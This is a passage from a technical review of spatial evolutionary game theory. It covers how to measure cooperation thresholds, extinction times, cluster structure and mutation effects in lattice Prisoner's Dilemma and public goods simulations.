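In the spatial public goods game with groups of five, Perc located the onset of cooperation at r = 3.7443 ± 0.0004 for K = 0.5. Near the threshold he used grids of 2,048 by 2,048 and runs of up to three million steps. The exponent was 0.56 ± 0.02, again consistent with directed percolation. The cooperators' share rises from zero at the threshold to one half at r = 3.98, an increase in r of only 0.24. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, defectors vanish once r exceeds 5.49.

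The two thresholds lie on either side of the own-payoff threshold of r = 5. Imitating cooperators survive when r is between 3.74 and 5, although each could earn more by defecting, and defectors survive between 5 and 5.49, where cooperating would earn each of them more.

Javarone and Battiston studied how noise (K) affects the range of r in which both strategies survive, using 10,000 agents and 100 runs per setting. The range shrinks as K rises and narrows to r = 5 at about K = 10. Above that noise level, every run ended in a uniform state, and near r = 5 some runs ended in full cooperation and others in full defection. An average cooperator share of 50% there means that about half the runs ended in each state, and no run sustained a mixture. This is a good reason to report individual runs as well as the average.

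The evidence is less clear at low noise. Szolnoki and colleagues found that the threshold falls steadily as noise approaches zero. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) instead reports that cooperators on the square grid do best at an intermediate level of noise, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two agree on the triangular grid, where less noise always helps cooperators. Until someone explains the disagreement, a study that uses very low noise on the square grid should measure its own threshold.

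Thresholds also depend on how many groups each agent plays in, so the following numbers, which are for one group per agent, don't apply to the five-group game. In Takiguchi and Nemoto's random networks, cooperators survived down to r = 2.5 without noise, and the threshold rose to 5 as noise increased. Takiguchi and Nemoto also derived a lower limit of r = 5/3, which holds at any noise level under their approximation. The best-placed cooperator on the edge of a cluster has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4r/5 − 1, while the worst-placed defector next to a cooperator earns r/5. If r is below 5/3, even this cooperator earns less than this defector, so cooperators lose ground everywhere.

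*TUC-PPO* uses the Fermi rule as a baseline for learning algorithms at r = 3.3 on a 200 by 200 grid. Defectors started in the upper half and cooperators in the lower half, and defectors took over the whole grid before 300 iterations. This value of r is about 12% below the threshold for K = 0.5, so we would expect cooperators to die out. In the paper's runs at other values of r, imitators kept some cooperators only above 3.7, which also fits the threshold.

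However, the figure of 300 iterations depends on the grid's size. Because the edges are periodic, defectors could spread into the band of cooperators from both sides, and each front had to advance 50 rows to reach the middle. So the fronts moved at least one row every six iterations. Fronts moving at the same speed would need twice as long on a grid twice as wide.

### Updating, movement and networks

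The power law applies only if cooperators dwindle gradually as conditions worsen, but under some update schemes they collapse suddenly. In the semi-synchronous experiments described earlier, where each agent updates with probability p at every step, Saif and Gade found that the long-run share of cooperators drops abruptly to zero as p is lowered past a threshold. Just below the threshold, the share held steady for a long time before collapsing. The average time to collapse grew exponentially as p approached the threshold, and some runs took more than a million steps to collapse. In such a system, a steady share of cooperators doesn't show that they will survive.

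These agents copied their best-paid neighbour, but that rule doesn't always produce a jump. In *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications*, Saif and Gade (2009) kept the rule and still updated all agents at once, but made each cooperator turn into a defector with probability p at every step. At b = 1.05, cooperators died out gradually as p approached 0.2708, and the transition had all the critical exponents of directed percolation. Universal defection is still an absorbing state because the random switching can only create defectors.

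Letting agents move around the grid still cannot bring back an extinct strategy, but it can shift the threshold by breaking up clusters. If agents swap places very often between updates, each meets a nearly random sample of the population, and the grid behaves like a well-mixed population. Cooperators then die out at any b above 1 if there is no self-play, and at any r below 5. As movement increases from none to this limit, the threshold need not shift steadily.

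Empty sites can help cooperators. *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation* (2012) studied the public goods game on partly empty grids. On a full triangular grid, cooperators died out when r/G fell below 0.65, where r is the factor that multiplies contributions and G is the group size. When only about 55% of sites were occupied, cooperators could dominate at lower values of r/G. That occupancy is just above the 50% density at which occupied sites on a triangular grid first connect one side to the other.

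The effect of the network depends on noise. Szabó and colleagues compared networks on which every agent has four neighbours. On the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners, cooperators survive temptations up to b = 1.5 when noise is close to zero, and this limit falls as noise rises. On the square grid at the same low noise, they hardly survive above b = 1. *Cooperation in noisy case* describes a similar contrast between two kinds of random network. Cooperators did best at low noise on the network built from triangles that share single corners, and at high noise on the one with as few loops as possible.

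Random connections also change the exponents, because they put any two agents only a few links apart. On such networks, the share of cooperators falls linearly near a gradual threshold, and at the threshold the proportion of surviving runs falls as 1/time instead of time^(−0.45). If agents differ permanently, for example in how much they contribute or how many neighbours they have, the usual conditions for directed percolation fail, and its exponents may not apply.

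### Telling extinction from an accident

Cooperators may die out by chance, so a run that ends in universal defection does not by itself show that they are bound to die out at those parameters. If some cooperators remain when a run stops, they might still have died out in a longer run.

Small grids are one source of error. Perc found that a 128 by 128 grid distorts both transitions in the public goods game. When cooperators are scarce, a small grid holds only a few colonies, which may all vanish at once by chance.

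The choice of starting population can also give a misleading result. At r = 4.4 and K = 0.5, a lone cooperator nearly always dies out, although cooperators survive easily if they start as a random half of the population. Villegas and Meloni located a threshold accurately with many runs from a single cooperator, but one run in which the cooperator dies out is almost no evidence that cooperation can't survive. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a related effect in Nowak and May's synchronous model, where the final share of cooperators on grids of a million sites varied much more between runs that started with few cooperators.

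In some games, the starting share of cooperators decides the outcome even in a very large population. Villegas and Meloni studied random networks on which agents play both two-player and three-player games. With T = 1.1, S = −0.1 and equal numbers of each kind of game, their formula gives a critical share of 21%. Below that share, cooperation dies out, and above it, cooperation settles at around 79%. The range of starting shares with an uncertain outcome shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the population size. Reporting only runs that began with 10% cooperators would suggest that cooperation is impossible.

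Close to a threshold, the main problem is that the share of cooperators changes slowly. At the threshold, it falls roughly as time^(−0.45), so a run ten times as long reduces it by a factor of only 2.8. On an ordinary plot, the curve seems to have levelled off. Away from the threshold, the share does settle, but it takes longer the smaller the distance to the threshold. In their model with spontaneous defection, Saif and Gade found that the settling time grows roughly as distance^(−1.295). At that rate, a population that needs 1,000 steps to settle at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold will need about 20,000 at 0.01 and 390,000 at 0.001.

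#### How lifetime depends on grid size

The clearest way to distinguish these cases is to measure how the time to extinction changes with the size of the grid.

Where cooperators are bound to die out, the number of colonies soon shrinks by a constant proportion per unit of time, so a population of N agents loses its last cooperator after a time proportional to ln N. Where cooperators can survive, they die out only if all the colonies fail at nearly the same time, because any survivors spread back into the empty areas. If one large block of the grid has probability q of losing its cooperators in a given period, m independent blocks have probability q^m of all losing them in that period. The time until cooperators die out therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents.

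At the threshold, the lifetime grows as a power of the grid's side L. Villegas and Meloni found that the size of the grid begins to matter after about L^1.77 steps, or roughly 3,400 for L = 100 and 11,600 for L = 200. In well-mixed populations, the lifetime at the threshold grows only as the square root of the population size N.

| Parameters | Growth of lifetime | Effect of doubling the grid's side |
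|---|---|---|
| Cooperators bound to die out | proportional to ln N | adds a fixed number of steps |
| At the threshold | proportional to L^1.77 | multiplies lifetime by 3.4 |
| Cooperators able to survive | exponential in N | raises lifetime to roughly its fourth power |

In the last case, cooperators that survive for 1,000 steps on a 50 by 50 grid might survive for around 10^12 steps on a 100 by 100 grid. These rules apply to random starts and gradual transitions. If cooperators start in one solid block, defectors can only invade from its edges, so the block's lifetime grows in proportion to L, even far inside the region of extinction.

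### A procedure

The following steps suit a four-neighbour grid with random-order updating. The sizes are suggestions based on the results above. Noisier models need longer runs; at K = 10 without self-play, Santos and colleagues needed runs about ten times as long as at K = 1.

1. **Find the rough threshold.** Use a 200 by 200 periodic grid with half the agents cooperating at random. Make ten runs of 10,000 steps at each setting and average the share of cooperators over the last 5,000. Steps of 0.05 in b or 0.1 in r are fine enough, except in the Prisoner's Dilemma without self-play, where the whole range of interest calls for steps of about 0.005.
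2. **Refine it.** Near the rough threshold, use grids of at least 400 a side, runs of 100,000 steps and a spacing ten times finer. Plot the share of cooperators against time with both axes logarithmic. If the curve bends downwards, cooperators are dying out, and if it levels off, they are surviving. The curve that stays straight, with a slope near −0.45, marks the threshold. To fix the threshold to three or four decimals, use grids of 1,000 to 2,000 a side and about a million steps.
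3. **Measure lifetimes.** At each setting that matters for the study's conclusion, make 100 runs on grids of 50, 100 and 200 a side, and stop each at extinction or after 100,000 steps. For each size, plot the proportion of runs that still contain cooperators against time. Compare the median lifetimes with the table above.
4. **Change the start.** Repeat the runs with 10% and 90% cooperators and with a solid block of cooperators. If the outcome depends on the starting share even on large grids, look for a critical share, and do not expect a single threshold to describe the results.

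The number of runs limits what a study can conclude. If all ten runs end in defection, the true chance that cooperators survive could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 such runs, that upper limit falls to 3%.

A single processor is enough for step 3. Perc's timings imply that one processor in 2017 handled about ten million updates a second, and at that speed all 300 runs would take at most 15 hours. The largest grids need more computing power. A million steps on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid took nearly a month on that processor, but less than an hour and a half on a graphics card.

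A report should include everything that can shift the threshold: the payoffs, whether agents play themselves, how many groups they play in, the formula in which K appears, the network and the update order. It should also state the grid size, the starting pattern, the number and length of runs, and how many runs ended in universal defection and when. If a run stopped while cooperators remained, we know only that they would have lasted longer than the run, so its length should not be averaged in as the time they died out.

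Near a threshold, the average share of cooperators also depends on whether it includes the runs in which they died out. Santos and colleagues tracked the share over time only in surviving runs. This helps when measuring exponents, but it makes cooperation look more secure than it is if cooperators have already died out in many runs. Reporting the proportion of surviving runs alongside the average avoids this problem.

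## Measuring the clusters that keep cooperators alive

When imitating cooperators survive on a grid, they do so in clusters. Most papers illustrate this with snapshots, which are pictures of the grid with each site coloured by strategy. Researchers also choose special starting patterns, count and measure the clusters, and compare payoffs on the two sides of a cluster's edge. None of these methods alone is enough to show that clustering keeps the cooperators alive.

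### Snapshots and prepared starts

Snapshots can show differences between grids that have the same share of cooperators. Wang, Perc and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game*, compared the Fermi rule with a rule under which agents weigh the average payoffs of both strategies in their neighbourhood. They show one 100 by 100 grid for each rule, both with about 52% cooperators. The grid under the Fermi rule had 77 clusters, the largest with 3,042 members, while the other had 439, the largest with 427. A single snapshot can't show whether clusters are growing or shrinking, so a paper should print several from the same run and give their times.

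What a run can establish also depends on how it starts.

| Starting pattern | What a run can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies placed at random | whether lasting clusters form by themselves | which shapes made the difference |
| Two solid halves | which strategy gains ground along a straight border | whether straight borders ever form |
| A planted block | whether a cluster of that shape grows | how often such a cluster arises |

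With deterministic copying, a prepared start can give an exact threshold. *Evolution of cooperation in spatial traveler's dilemma game* (2012) derives one for a different social dilemma on the four-neighbour grid. Cooperators take over the grid on one side of the threshold and die out on the other. Exactly at the threshold, the starting pattern never changes. Prepared starts can also test whether results depend on a lucky start. *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* does this by beginning some runs from patterns chosen to be unfavourable to cooperators.

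### Counting clusters and pairs

A cluster is a set of cooperators connected through neighbour links. Two cooperators that touch only at a corner are linked if each agent has eight neighbours, but not if it has four. Before the first update, randomly placed cooperators form a cluster that spans a large grid once their share exceeds about 59% with four neighbours, or about 41% with eight. A random half-and-half start on the eight-neighbour grid therefore contains a spanning cluster. In *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Rong and Wang (2015) asked how many cooperators a population must start with for a spanning cluster to emerge from the game. They found a sharp threshold, whose nature depends on b.

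Cluster size can be averaged over clusters or over cooperators. Near the extinction threshold, another Fermi-rule snapshot from Wang, Perc and colleagues has about 1,900 cooperators in 99 clusters, or 19 per cluster. They report an average of 70 because they weight each cluster by its size, which gives the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen cooperator belongs to. Both figures are correct, but a comparison between papers must use the same kind of average.

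They also report that cooperators need a cluster size of at least 76 to survive under the Fermi rule, but only 6.6 under their own rule. These numbers are averages over surviving populations close to extinction, not the size at which an individual cluster becomes safe. In the snapshot with the average of 70, clusters ranged from 1 to 162 cooperators.

In *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior* (2013), Shigaki, Wang and colleagues measured cluster shape with an index from −1 to 1 that compares the links inside a cluster with its links to defectors. The index is positive if more of the links are internal, and they interpret a positive value as a sign of a compact cluster. However, the index also depends on size. With four neighbours per agent, a two-by-two square has 4 internal links and 8 external ones, so its index is negative. A three-by-three square has 12 of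 each, and the index is positive only for squares of four by four or larger. A rise in the index may therefore mean only that clusters have grown.

Pair correlations avoid the need to define clusters. Let ρ be the share of cooperators and m the share of neighbouring pairs in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. If all agents have the same number of neighbours,

chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates = 1 − m/(2ρ).

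This chance is ρ in a random arrangement. With 20% cooperators, for example, a random arrangement has m = 0.32. If a simulation with the same share of cooperators has m = 0.12, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.7 rather than 0.2.

In that example, with four neighbours, cooperators earn 2.8 on average and defectors 0.3b. The cooperators could still be declining in number, because agents only change strategy at the edges of clusters. The averages also include cooperators deep inside clusters and defectors far from any cluster. Pair correlations show that neighbours tend to share a strategy, but predicting what happens next requires the payoffs at the edges.

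In *Spatial social dilemmas*, Vainstein and Arenzon (2019) used m, the share of mixed pairs, to measure the total perimeter of clusters. They held T at 1.4 and raised the sucker's payoff S, with all agents simultaneously copying their neighbour with the highest payoff. As S rose, m increased almost steadily, while the share of cooperators went up and down. Cooperators formed compact groups at S = 0 and looser ones, with more defectors along their edges, at higher S. Reducing cooperators' losses from exploitation mainly increased their contact with defectors.

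### Shrinking first, then expanding

In a run that starts from a random state, the share of cooperators often falls sharply before it recovers. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this on a 40 by 40 grid where half the agents cooperated at the start. Cooperators were soon confined to a few small islands, which then expanded until cooperators were the majority. *Effect of Heterogeneous Investments on the Evolution of Cooperation* reports the same fall and rise in the spatial public goods game at r = 5.

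Overlapping groups of researchers named these phases in two 2013 papers. In *Insight into the so-called spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2013) distinguish an enduring period, when cooperators try to resist invasion, from an expanding period, when the surviving clusters spread. They conclude that the final level of cooperation depends on whether compact clusters form by the end of the enduring period and how those clusters then expand.

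Shigaki and colleagues studied how the starting share of cooperators affects the two periods. They used 10,000 agents on a four-neighbour grid, where each agent copied whoever had the highest payoff in its neighbourhood. The final share of cooperators was highest when only about 15% of agents cooperated at the start. With fewer initial cooperators, most runs ended in universal defection during the enduring period. Cooperators always survived when the starting share was above 15%, but more defectors remained among them.

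Clusters can hinder each other's growth. When 15% of agents started as cooperators, a few clusters survived and had room to grow. When 85% did, many clusters survived and soon met. Vainstein and Arenzon explain that a defector between two clusters has cooperators on both sides, so it earns a lot and its neighbours copy it. The number of clusters at the end of the enduring period is therefore a poor predictor of the final level of cooperation.

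A fall and then a rise in the share of cooperators is better evidence for spatial reciprocity than a snapshot. Suppose cooperators fall from 50% to 10% and then climb to 60%. They pass 30% on the way down and again on the way up. This could not happen in a large well-mixed population of imitators, where the share alone determines whether cooperators gain or lose ground. On the grid, the two moments differ in how the cooperators are arranged. The argument does not apply to reinforcement learners, because their reward estimates also change between the two moments and they may cooperate without forming clusters.

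### A block of nine cooperators

The payoffs at a cluster's edge are easy to work out by hand for small blocks. One example is a three-by-three block of cooperators surrounded by defectors on the eight-neighbour grid, in the one-parameter game with temptation T and no self-play. The nine numbers in the middle are the cooperators' payoffs, and the rest are the payoffs of the defectors around them.

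| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2T | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2T |
| 3T | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3T |
| 2T | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2T |
| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |

Under unconditional imitation, each agent copies its best-paid neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did.

1. The best-placed defectors face the middle of a side and earn 3T. The highest-paid cooperator each can see earns 5, so they join the block if 3T is below 5, that is, if T is below 5/3. The defectors on either side of them see the same cooperator and join too.
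2. All eight outer cooperators touch the centre, which earns 8. They switch only if they can see a defector that earns more than 8, which requires T to be above 8/3.

So the block grows if T is below 5/3, and between 5/3 and 8/3 it neither grows nor shrinks. If T is below 3/2, the four defectors at the diagonal corners also join in the first step, making the block a five-by-five square. With self-play, each cooperator earns 1 more, which raises the limits of 5/3 and 8/3 to 2 and 3.

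The same calculation applies to a straight border of any length, where cooperators earn 5 and defectors 3T. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) uses this to explain an older rule of thumb that cooperation spreads on a grid if a three-by-three cluster can grow. The paper confirms the rule for unconditional imitation with eight neighbours, where even a two-by-three block is enough.

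The calculation assumes no other cooperators are nearby. A stray cooperator beside one of the best-placed defectors raises that defector's payoff from 3T to 4T, and two raise it to 5T. At T = 1.7, 5T is 8.5, more than the centre of the block earns, so the cooperators next to that defector switch to defection.

### Which shapes survive

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, counted how often such blocks arise from random starts. The study used unconditional imitation with synchronous updating on a 100 by 100 grid with eight neighbours. For comparison, it used a random regular graph, a network where each of 10,000 agents has eight partners chosen at random. Each setting had 1,000 runs of about 100 steps, with half the agents cooperating at the start. A program classified every cluster by shape and labelled it stable if it had exactly the same members as one step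 earlier.

| T | Share of cooperators, grid | Stable clusters in 1,000 runs, grid | Share of cooperators, random graph | Stable clusters in 1,000 runs, random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.94 | 6 | 0.92 | 730 |
| 1.45 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1.55 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.003 | 312 |
| 1.60 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.002 | 1,044 |
| 1.65 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.003 | 1,997 |
| 1.67 | 0.00022 | 226 | 0.004 | 2,094 |
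| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 50 | 0.004 | 2,769 |
| 2.00 | 0.000008 | 8 | 0.0003 | 293 |

The number of stable clusters is a poor measure of how secure cooperation is. At T = 1.10, 94% of agents cooperated, but there were only six stable clusters in 1,000 runs. Even a cluster that fills the grid counts as unstable if one agent at its edge keeps switching back and forth. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* describes such agents, which may keep switching forever while the share of cooperators hardly changes.

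At T = 1.67 and above, every stable cluster on the grid was a full rectangle at least three agents wide. At 1.67, 77% were three by three and 19% were three by four. The average cooperator share of 0.00022 equals 2.2 cooperators per run, but each run had either none or at least nine, because the smallest surviving block has nine members. If the 226 blocks were spread randomly over the runs, about 80% of runs had no cooperators left.

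#### Why cooperation collapses near T = 5/3

Under unconditional imitation, T affects the outcome only through the ranking of payoffs, so the results stay the same until T reaches a value at which two payoffs tie. The results for T = 1.65 and 1.66 are identical, as are those for 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70. T = 1.60 is one such tie, because a defector with five cooperating neighbours then earns exactly 8. Cooperation therefore collapses in two steps, from 0.88 to 0.21 at T = 8/5 (with 0.43 at the tie itself) and then to 0.0002 at T = 5/3.

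Segovia-Martin attributes the collapse to a shortage of viable seeds. When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, rectangles can still grow, but the irregular shapes that spread cooperation at lower T stop growing or break up. This explanation fits the first step. The second step occurs exactly where rectangles also stop growing, so a shortage of seeds only partly explains it.

The paper also suggests that when T is between 8/5 and 5/3, clusters grow too slowly to merge before the runs end, and it treats 5 − 3T as their growth speed. Under unconditional imitation, however, the size of the payoff lead does not affect the speed. An isolated block advances by one site per step on each side as long as 5 > 3T, so it could cross the grid in about 50 steps.

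The variation between runs suggests a different explanation. At T = 1.65 the share of cooperators had a mean of 0.209 and a standard deviation of 0.140. We would expect these values if cooperators had died out in about 31% of runs and made up about 30% of the population in the others. The number of clusters, which had a mean of 64.6 and a standard deviation of 43.3, implies the same split. So it seems that nearly a third of runs had no viable seed, and that in the rest cooperators spread until defectors pushed back. Szabó and Tőke describe such a contest in the version with self-play, where cooperators advance along straight borders and defectors along irregular ones. It occurs for b between 9/5 and 2, which corresponds to 8/5 to 5/3 without self-play.

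A random half-and-half grid of this size starts with about 20 three-by-three blocks of cooperators, but when T is above 5/3, fewer than one run in four ends with a surviving block. Most of the early blocks presumably fail because other cooperators nearby raise the payoffs of the defectors at the blocks' edges. The drop from 50 surviving blocks to 8 at T = 2 fits this explanation, because at that value a single cooperator outside the block can raise a best-placed defector's payoff to 8, equal to that of the cooperator at the block's centre.

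#### Stars on random graphs

Random regular graphs have very few triangles, so they cannot contain compact blocks. The clusters that survived there were usually stars, each with a cooperator at the hub whose eight partners all cooperate. The hub earns 8 and each partner earns 1. The partners copy the hub as long as no defector beside them earns more than 8, which keeps a completed star stable. The defectors outside earn at least T and see only cooperators earning 1, so they do not join and the star cannot grow.

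Cooperation collapsed at a much lower T on the random graph, falling to 0.19 by T = 1.45, compared with 0.88 on the grid. But at T = 1.80, the random graph had about 2.8 stable clusters per run and the grid had 0.05. The grid helps cooperators as long as compact clusters can expand on it, but after that they survive better on the random graph. All the random-graph runs used the same graph, so the results may differ somewhat on other random graphs.

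### Why random copying wears clusters down

The three-by-three block is safe because the update rule makes every outer cooperator compare itself with the centre. Under the Fermi rule, an agent compares itself with one random neighbour, which for an outer cooperator is the centre only one time in eight.

At T = 1.6, a cooperator at the corner of a cluster earns 3. Five of its eight neighbours are defectors, earning 1.6, 3.2, 3.2, 4.8 and 4.8. Each time this cooperator updates, it turns defector with probability 40% at K = 0.5 and 47% at K = 0.1. As K approaches zero, the probability rises to 50%, because four of the eight neighbours are better-paid defectors. Reducing the noise does not protect the corner, because the cooperator still chooses at random which neighbour to copy.

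The block may also gain members. Summing over all the pairs along its edge at K = 0.5, we expect it to gain cooperators at a rate of about 2.2 per Monte Carlo step and lose them at a rate of 1.8, so the first change is slightly more likely to be a gain. But a gain can also weaken the edge. If one of the defectors earning 2T joins, the defector beside it, facing the middle of the side, then has four cooperating neighbours and earns 6.4 instead of 4.8. Before the change, one of the cooperators it touches earned more than it did, but now none of them earns more than 6. Under unconditional imitation with synchronous updating, the whole side would have moved at once and stayed straight.

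The difference is even larger on the four-neighbour grid. Vainstein and Arenzon found that, at T = 1.4 and S = 0, a two-by-two block is the smallest cluster of cooperators that can grow there when agents synchronously copy their highest-scoring neighbour. Each cooperator in the block earns 2 and each adjacent defector earns T, so an isolated block grows at any T below 2. Under the Fermi rule without self-play, however, cooperators die out when b is barely above 1.

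Rough cluster edges help explain the gap. A cooperator next to a defector has at most three cooperating neighbours, so it earns at most 3. A defector in a notch, with cooperators on three sides, earns 3b, which is more than any cooperator it touches earns when b is above 1. Random copying keeps creating these notches, and at low noise the defectors in them win nearly every comparison. Under unconditional imitation, the cooperators beside a notch can instead copy a cooperator behind them that earns 4, so they keep cooperating as long as b is below 4/3.

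Wang, Kokubo and colleagues also found that clusters expanded with smooth boundaries under deterministic copying, which let cooperators become dominant. Under stochastic copying, clusters expanded with rough boundaries, which did not let cooperators become dominant. *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) examines the edges of clusters in the public goods game. By payoffs alone, cooperators can expand along a straight edge once r/G is above 1/3, which means r above 5/3 for groups of five. Takiguchi and Nemoto derived the same limit for agents that play in one group each. This condition is necessary for growth but not sufficient. On the four-neighbour grid at low noise, defectors invaded clusters more often than the clusters expanded, and cooperation died out.

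Szabó and Tőke's result for the eight-neighbour grid shows that a block calculation can be badly misleading. With self-play, a block grows under unconditional imitation up to b = 2, but under the Fermi rule the extinction threshold was below 1.4. Near that threshold, clusters constantly drift, merge, split and vanish, so a list of surviving shapes like Segovia-Martin's would be out of date within a few steps. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* reports that in coordination games, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator, the outcome under random copying depended on the starting share of cooperators. This also suggests that no small set of special shapes decides the outcome.

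Cluster size still matters under the Fermi rule. In *Anomalous behavior of Replicator dynamics for the Prisoner's Dilemma on diluted lattices*, Leivas, Fernandes and Vainstein (2024) left many sites of a four-neighbour grid empty, which cut some groups of agents off from the rest. Cooperators and defectors were equally common at the start, and K was 0.1.

| b | Cooperators took over, groups of 3 to 100 agents | Cooperators took over, isolated groups of more than 100 |
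|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 34% | 98% |
| 1.03 | 27% | 95% |
| 1.05 | 20% | 62% |
| 1.06 | 17% | 26% |

These are groups of agents surrounded by empty sites. A cluster of 100 cooperators on a full grid is surrounded by defectors, so it would be much less safe than the right-hand column suggests.

Leivas and colleagues also devised a test for whether a pattern has merely frozen. They let the population settle under a rule that has agents copy only neighbours with higher payoffs, switched to the Fermi rule for between 0.5% and 10% of the run, then switched back. When fewer than 85% of sites were occupied, the population did not return to its earlier state, so the original pattern had lasted only because nothing disturbed it. When they instead briefly interrupted the Fermi rule with the first rule, nothing changed.

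### From visible clusters to their cause

Copying creates patches even when payoffs have no effect, as when K is very high. A snapshot showing patches of cooperators is therefore weak evidence that cooperators survive because they are clustered. A better test is to run the same model with payoffs switched off and compare cluster sizes and pair correlations between the two runs at the same share of cooperators.

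Another control, used in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, is to randomise players' neighbourhoods over the whole grid. If cooperators do just as well afterwards, their clusters were not what kept them alive. If they die out, the grid mattered, but this control does not show whether they needed compact clusters or just a few fixed partners.

To separate those two, *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* compares grids with random networks where agents have the same number of fixed partners. With four neighbours, the results were similar on both, so the geometry of the grid added little. With six or eight, the grids differed clearly from the random networks, which the paper attributes to the grids' triangles of mutually connected agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, the benefit of the grid over the full range of payoffs almost disappeared under every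 rule except unconditional imitation. The chapter *Other types of neighborhoods and other decision rules* provides both unconditional imitation and the Fermi rule in one program, so readers can easily check whether a result depends on which of the two they use.

More clustering does not always mean more cooperation. In *The topological issues of cooperation*, Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011) varied the clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, while keeping the number of neighbours fixed. They argue that cooperation should rise steadily with this coefficient if clusters are all that matter, but in many of their networks it did not. The results also depended on the initial share of cooperators. When half the agents cooperated at first, ordered networks ended with more cooperators than random ones, but when only 10% did, cooperators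 were more likely to survive on random networks.

Some papers draw a much stronger conclusion from clusters. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) concludes that they eliminate the full-defection absorbing state in a game whose payoffs change with the share of cooperators. On a 100 by 100 grid, cooperators persisted through 50 runs of 150,000 steps at each setting. But the agents revise their strategies by Fermi imitation, so a grid that loses its cooperators can never regain them. The runs show that populations that began with cooperators did not reach full defection within 150,000 steps. Measuring how the cooperators' survival time grows with the size of the grid would show whether these populations are likely to reach it in any practical time.

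## Letting the population out: mutation and rules that do not copy

The all-defector state is absorbing because imitators can become cooperators only by copying a cooperator, and none remain. Researchers can remove this restriction by letting agents occasionally switch strategy at random, or by replacing copying with a rule based on an agent's own payoffs. Either change lets the population leave universal defection, but it may not cooperate much afterwards.

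### Mutation

Mutation adds one step to the Fermi rule. Once the rule has picked agent X, X switches to the other strategy with a small probability μ, whatever anyone earns. Otherwise the update goes ahead as usual. For a defector with k neighbours, of whom m cooperate, the chance of turning cooperator when picked becomes

(1 − μ) × (m/k) × (average probability of copying one of those m cooperators) + μ.

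When m is 0, this chance is μ instead of 0, so universal defection is no longer absorbing. To have this effect, mutation must turn defectors into cooperators, whereas the spontaneous defection that Saif and Gade studied does the reverse.

Mutation in both directions also makes the long-run distribution, meaning the share of time a population spends in each state, independent of the starting state. From any state, the next updates may pick the cooperators one after another and turn each into a defector by mutation, after which nothing changes until N updates have passed. A population of N agents therefore has at least some probability ε > 0 of being in the all-defector state after N updates. If two populations run independently from different starts, both end each round of N updates in that state with probability at least ε². Once this happens, their future states have the same probabilities.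 The chance that it has not happened after m rounds is at most (1 − ε²)^m, which approaches zero as m grows, so the effect of the starting state disappears. Because ε is tiny, though, this may take far longer than any simulation runs.

On a 200 by 200 grid, one Monte Carlo step consists of 40,000 updates. At μ = 0.001, a population of defectors gains 40 new cooperators per step on average, and the chance that a step produces none is about 4 in a billion billion. At μ = 0.000001, a new cooperator appears about every 25 steps.

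Papers define the mutation rate differently. In some, a mutating agent always changes strategy. In others, it picks one of the two strategies at random, so half of all mutations have no effect, and a rate of 0.001 yields only 20 new cooperators per step.

### From one mutant to a cluster

Most of these mutants vanish almost at once. In the public goods game at r = 4.4 and K = 0.5, a lone cooperator lasts about one step. With 40 new cooperators appearing per step, the grid holds about 40 lone cooperators at any time, or 0.1% of the population. A simulation with mutation will therefore show a cooperator share of at least roughly μ even where cooperation cannot spread.

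A few cooperators side by side do much better. The table gives payoffs for small groups of cooperators surrounded by defectors at r = 4.4, and the chance that the next copy adds a cooperator instead of removing one.

| Cooperators | Payoff of each | Payoffs of adjacent defectors | Chance that the next change is a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | −0.6 | 1.76 | 0.9% |
| Two side by side | 1.16 | 2.64 to 3.52 | 2% |
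| Three in an L | 2.92 | 2.64 to 5.28 | 23% |
| Two-by-two block | 4.68 | 4.4 | 64% |

So a population that starts in universal defection needs a series of lucky events before cooperators can spread through their own success, and the mutation rate determines how long that takes. A rough calculation from these probabilities gives one L of three about every 200 steps on a 200 by 200 grid at μ = 0.001. At μ = 0.000001, it gives one about every half a million steps, and most of those die out too. A run of 100,000 steps at the lower rate would probably look trapped, although the state is no longer absorbing.

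In a well-mixed population there are no clusters to form, and a mutant's descendants must take over against the odds. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) describes what happens when mutations are rare: the population is uniform most of the time, and each mutant either takes over or dies out. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, then

time in full cooperation / time in full defection = chance that a lone cooperator takes over / chance that a lone defector takes over.

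In the 20-player Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, these chances are 0.36% and 19% at K = 100, so the population spends about 2% of its time in full cooperation. At K = 10, the ratio of the first chance to the second is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Mutation repeatedly moves the population out of universal defection, but the population nearly always returns immediately.

### Mutation in spatial simulations

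On a grid, mutation supplies new cooperators but also puts defectors inside existing clusters of cooperators. Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, ran the Fermi rule on a lattice of 961 agents. Without mutation, cooperators settled at a share of 0.55, but tended to decline when their share was below an unstable point at about 0.083. A mutation rate of 0.01 removed this trap, and the population reached the same level from both starts, as it must by the argument above. That level was only 0.28, about half the share without mutation.

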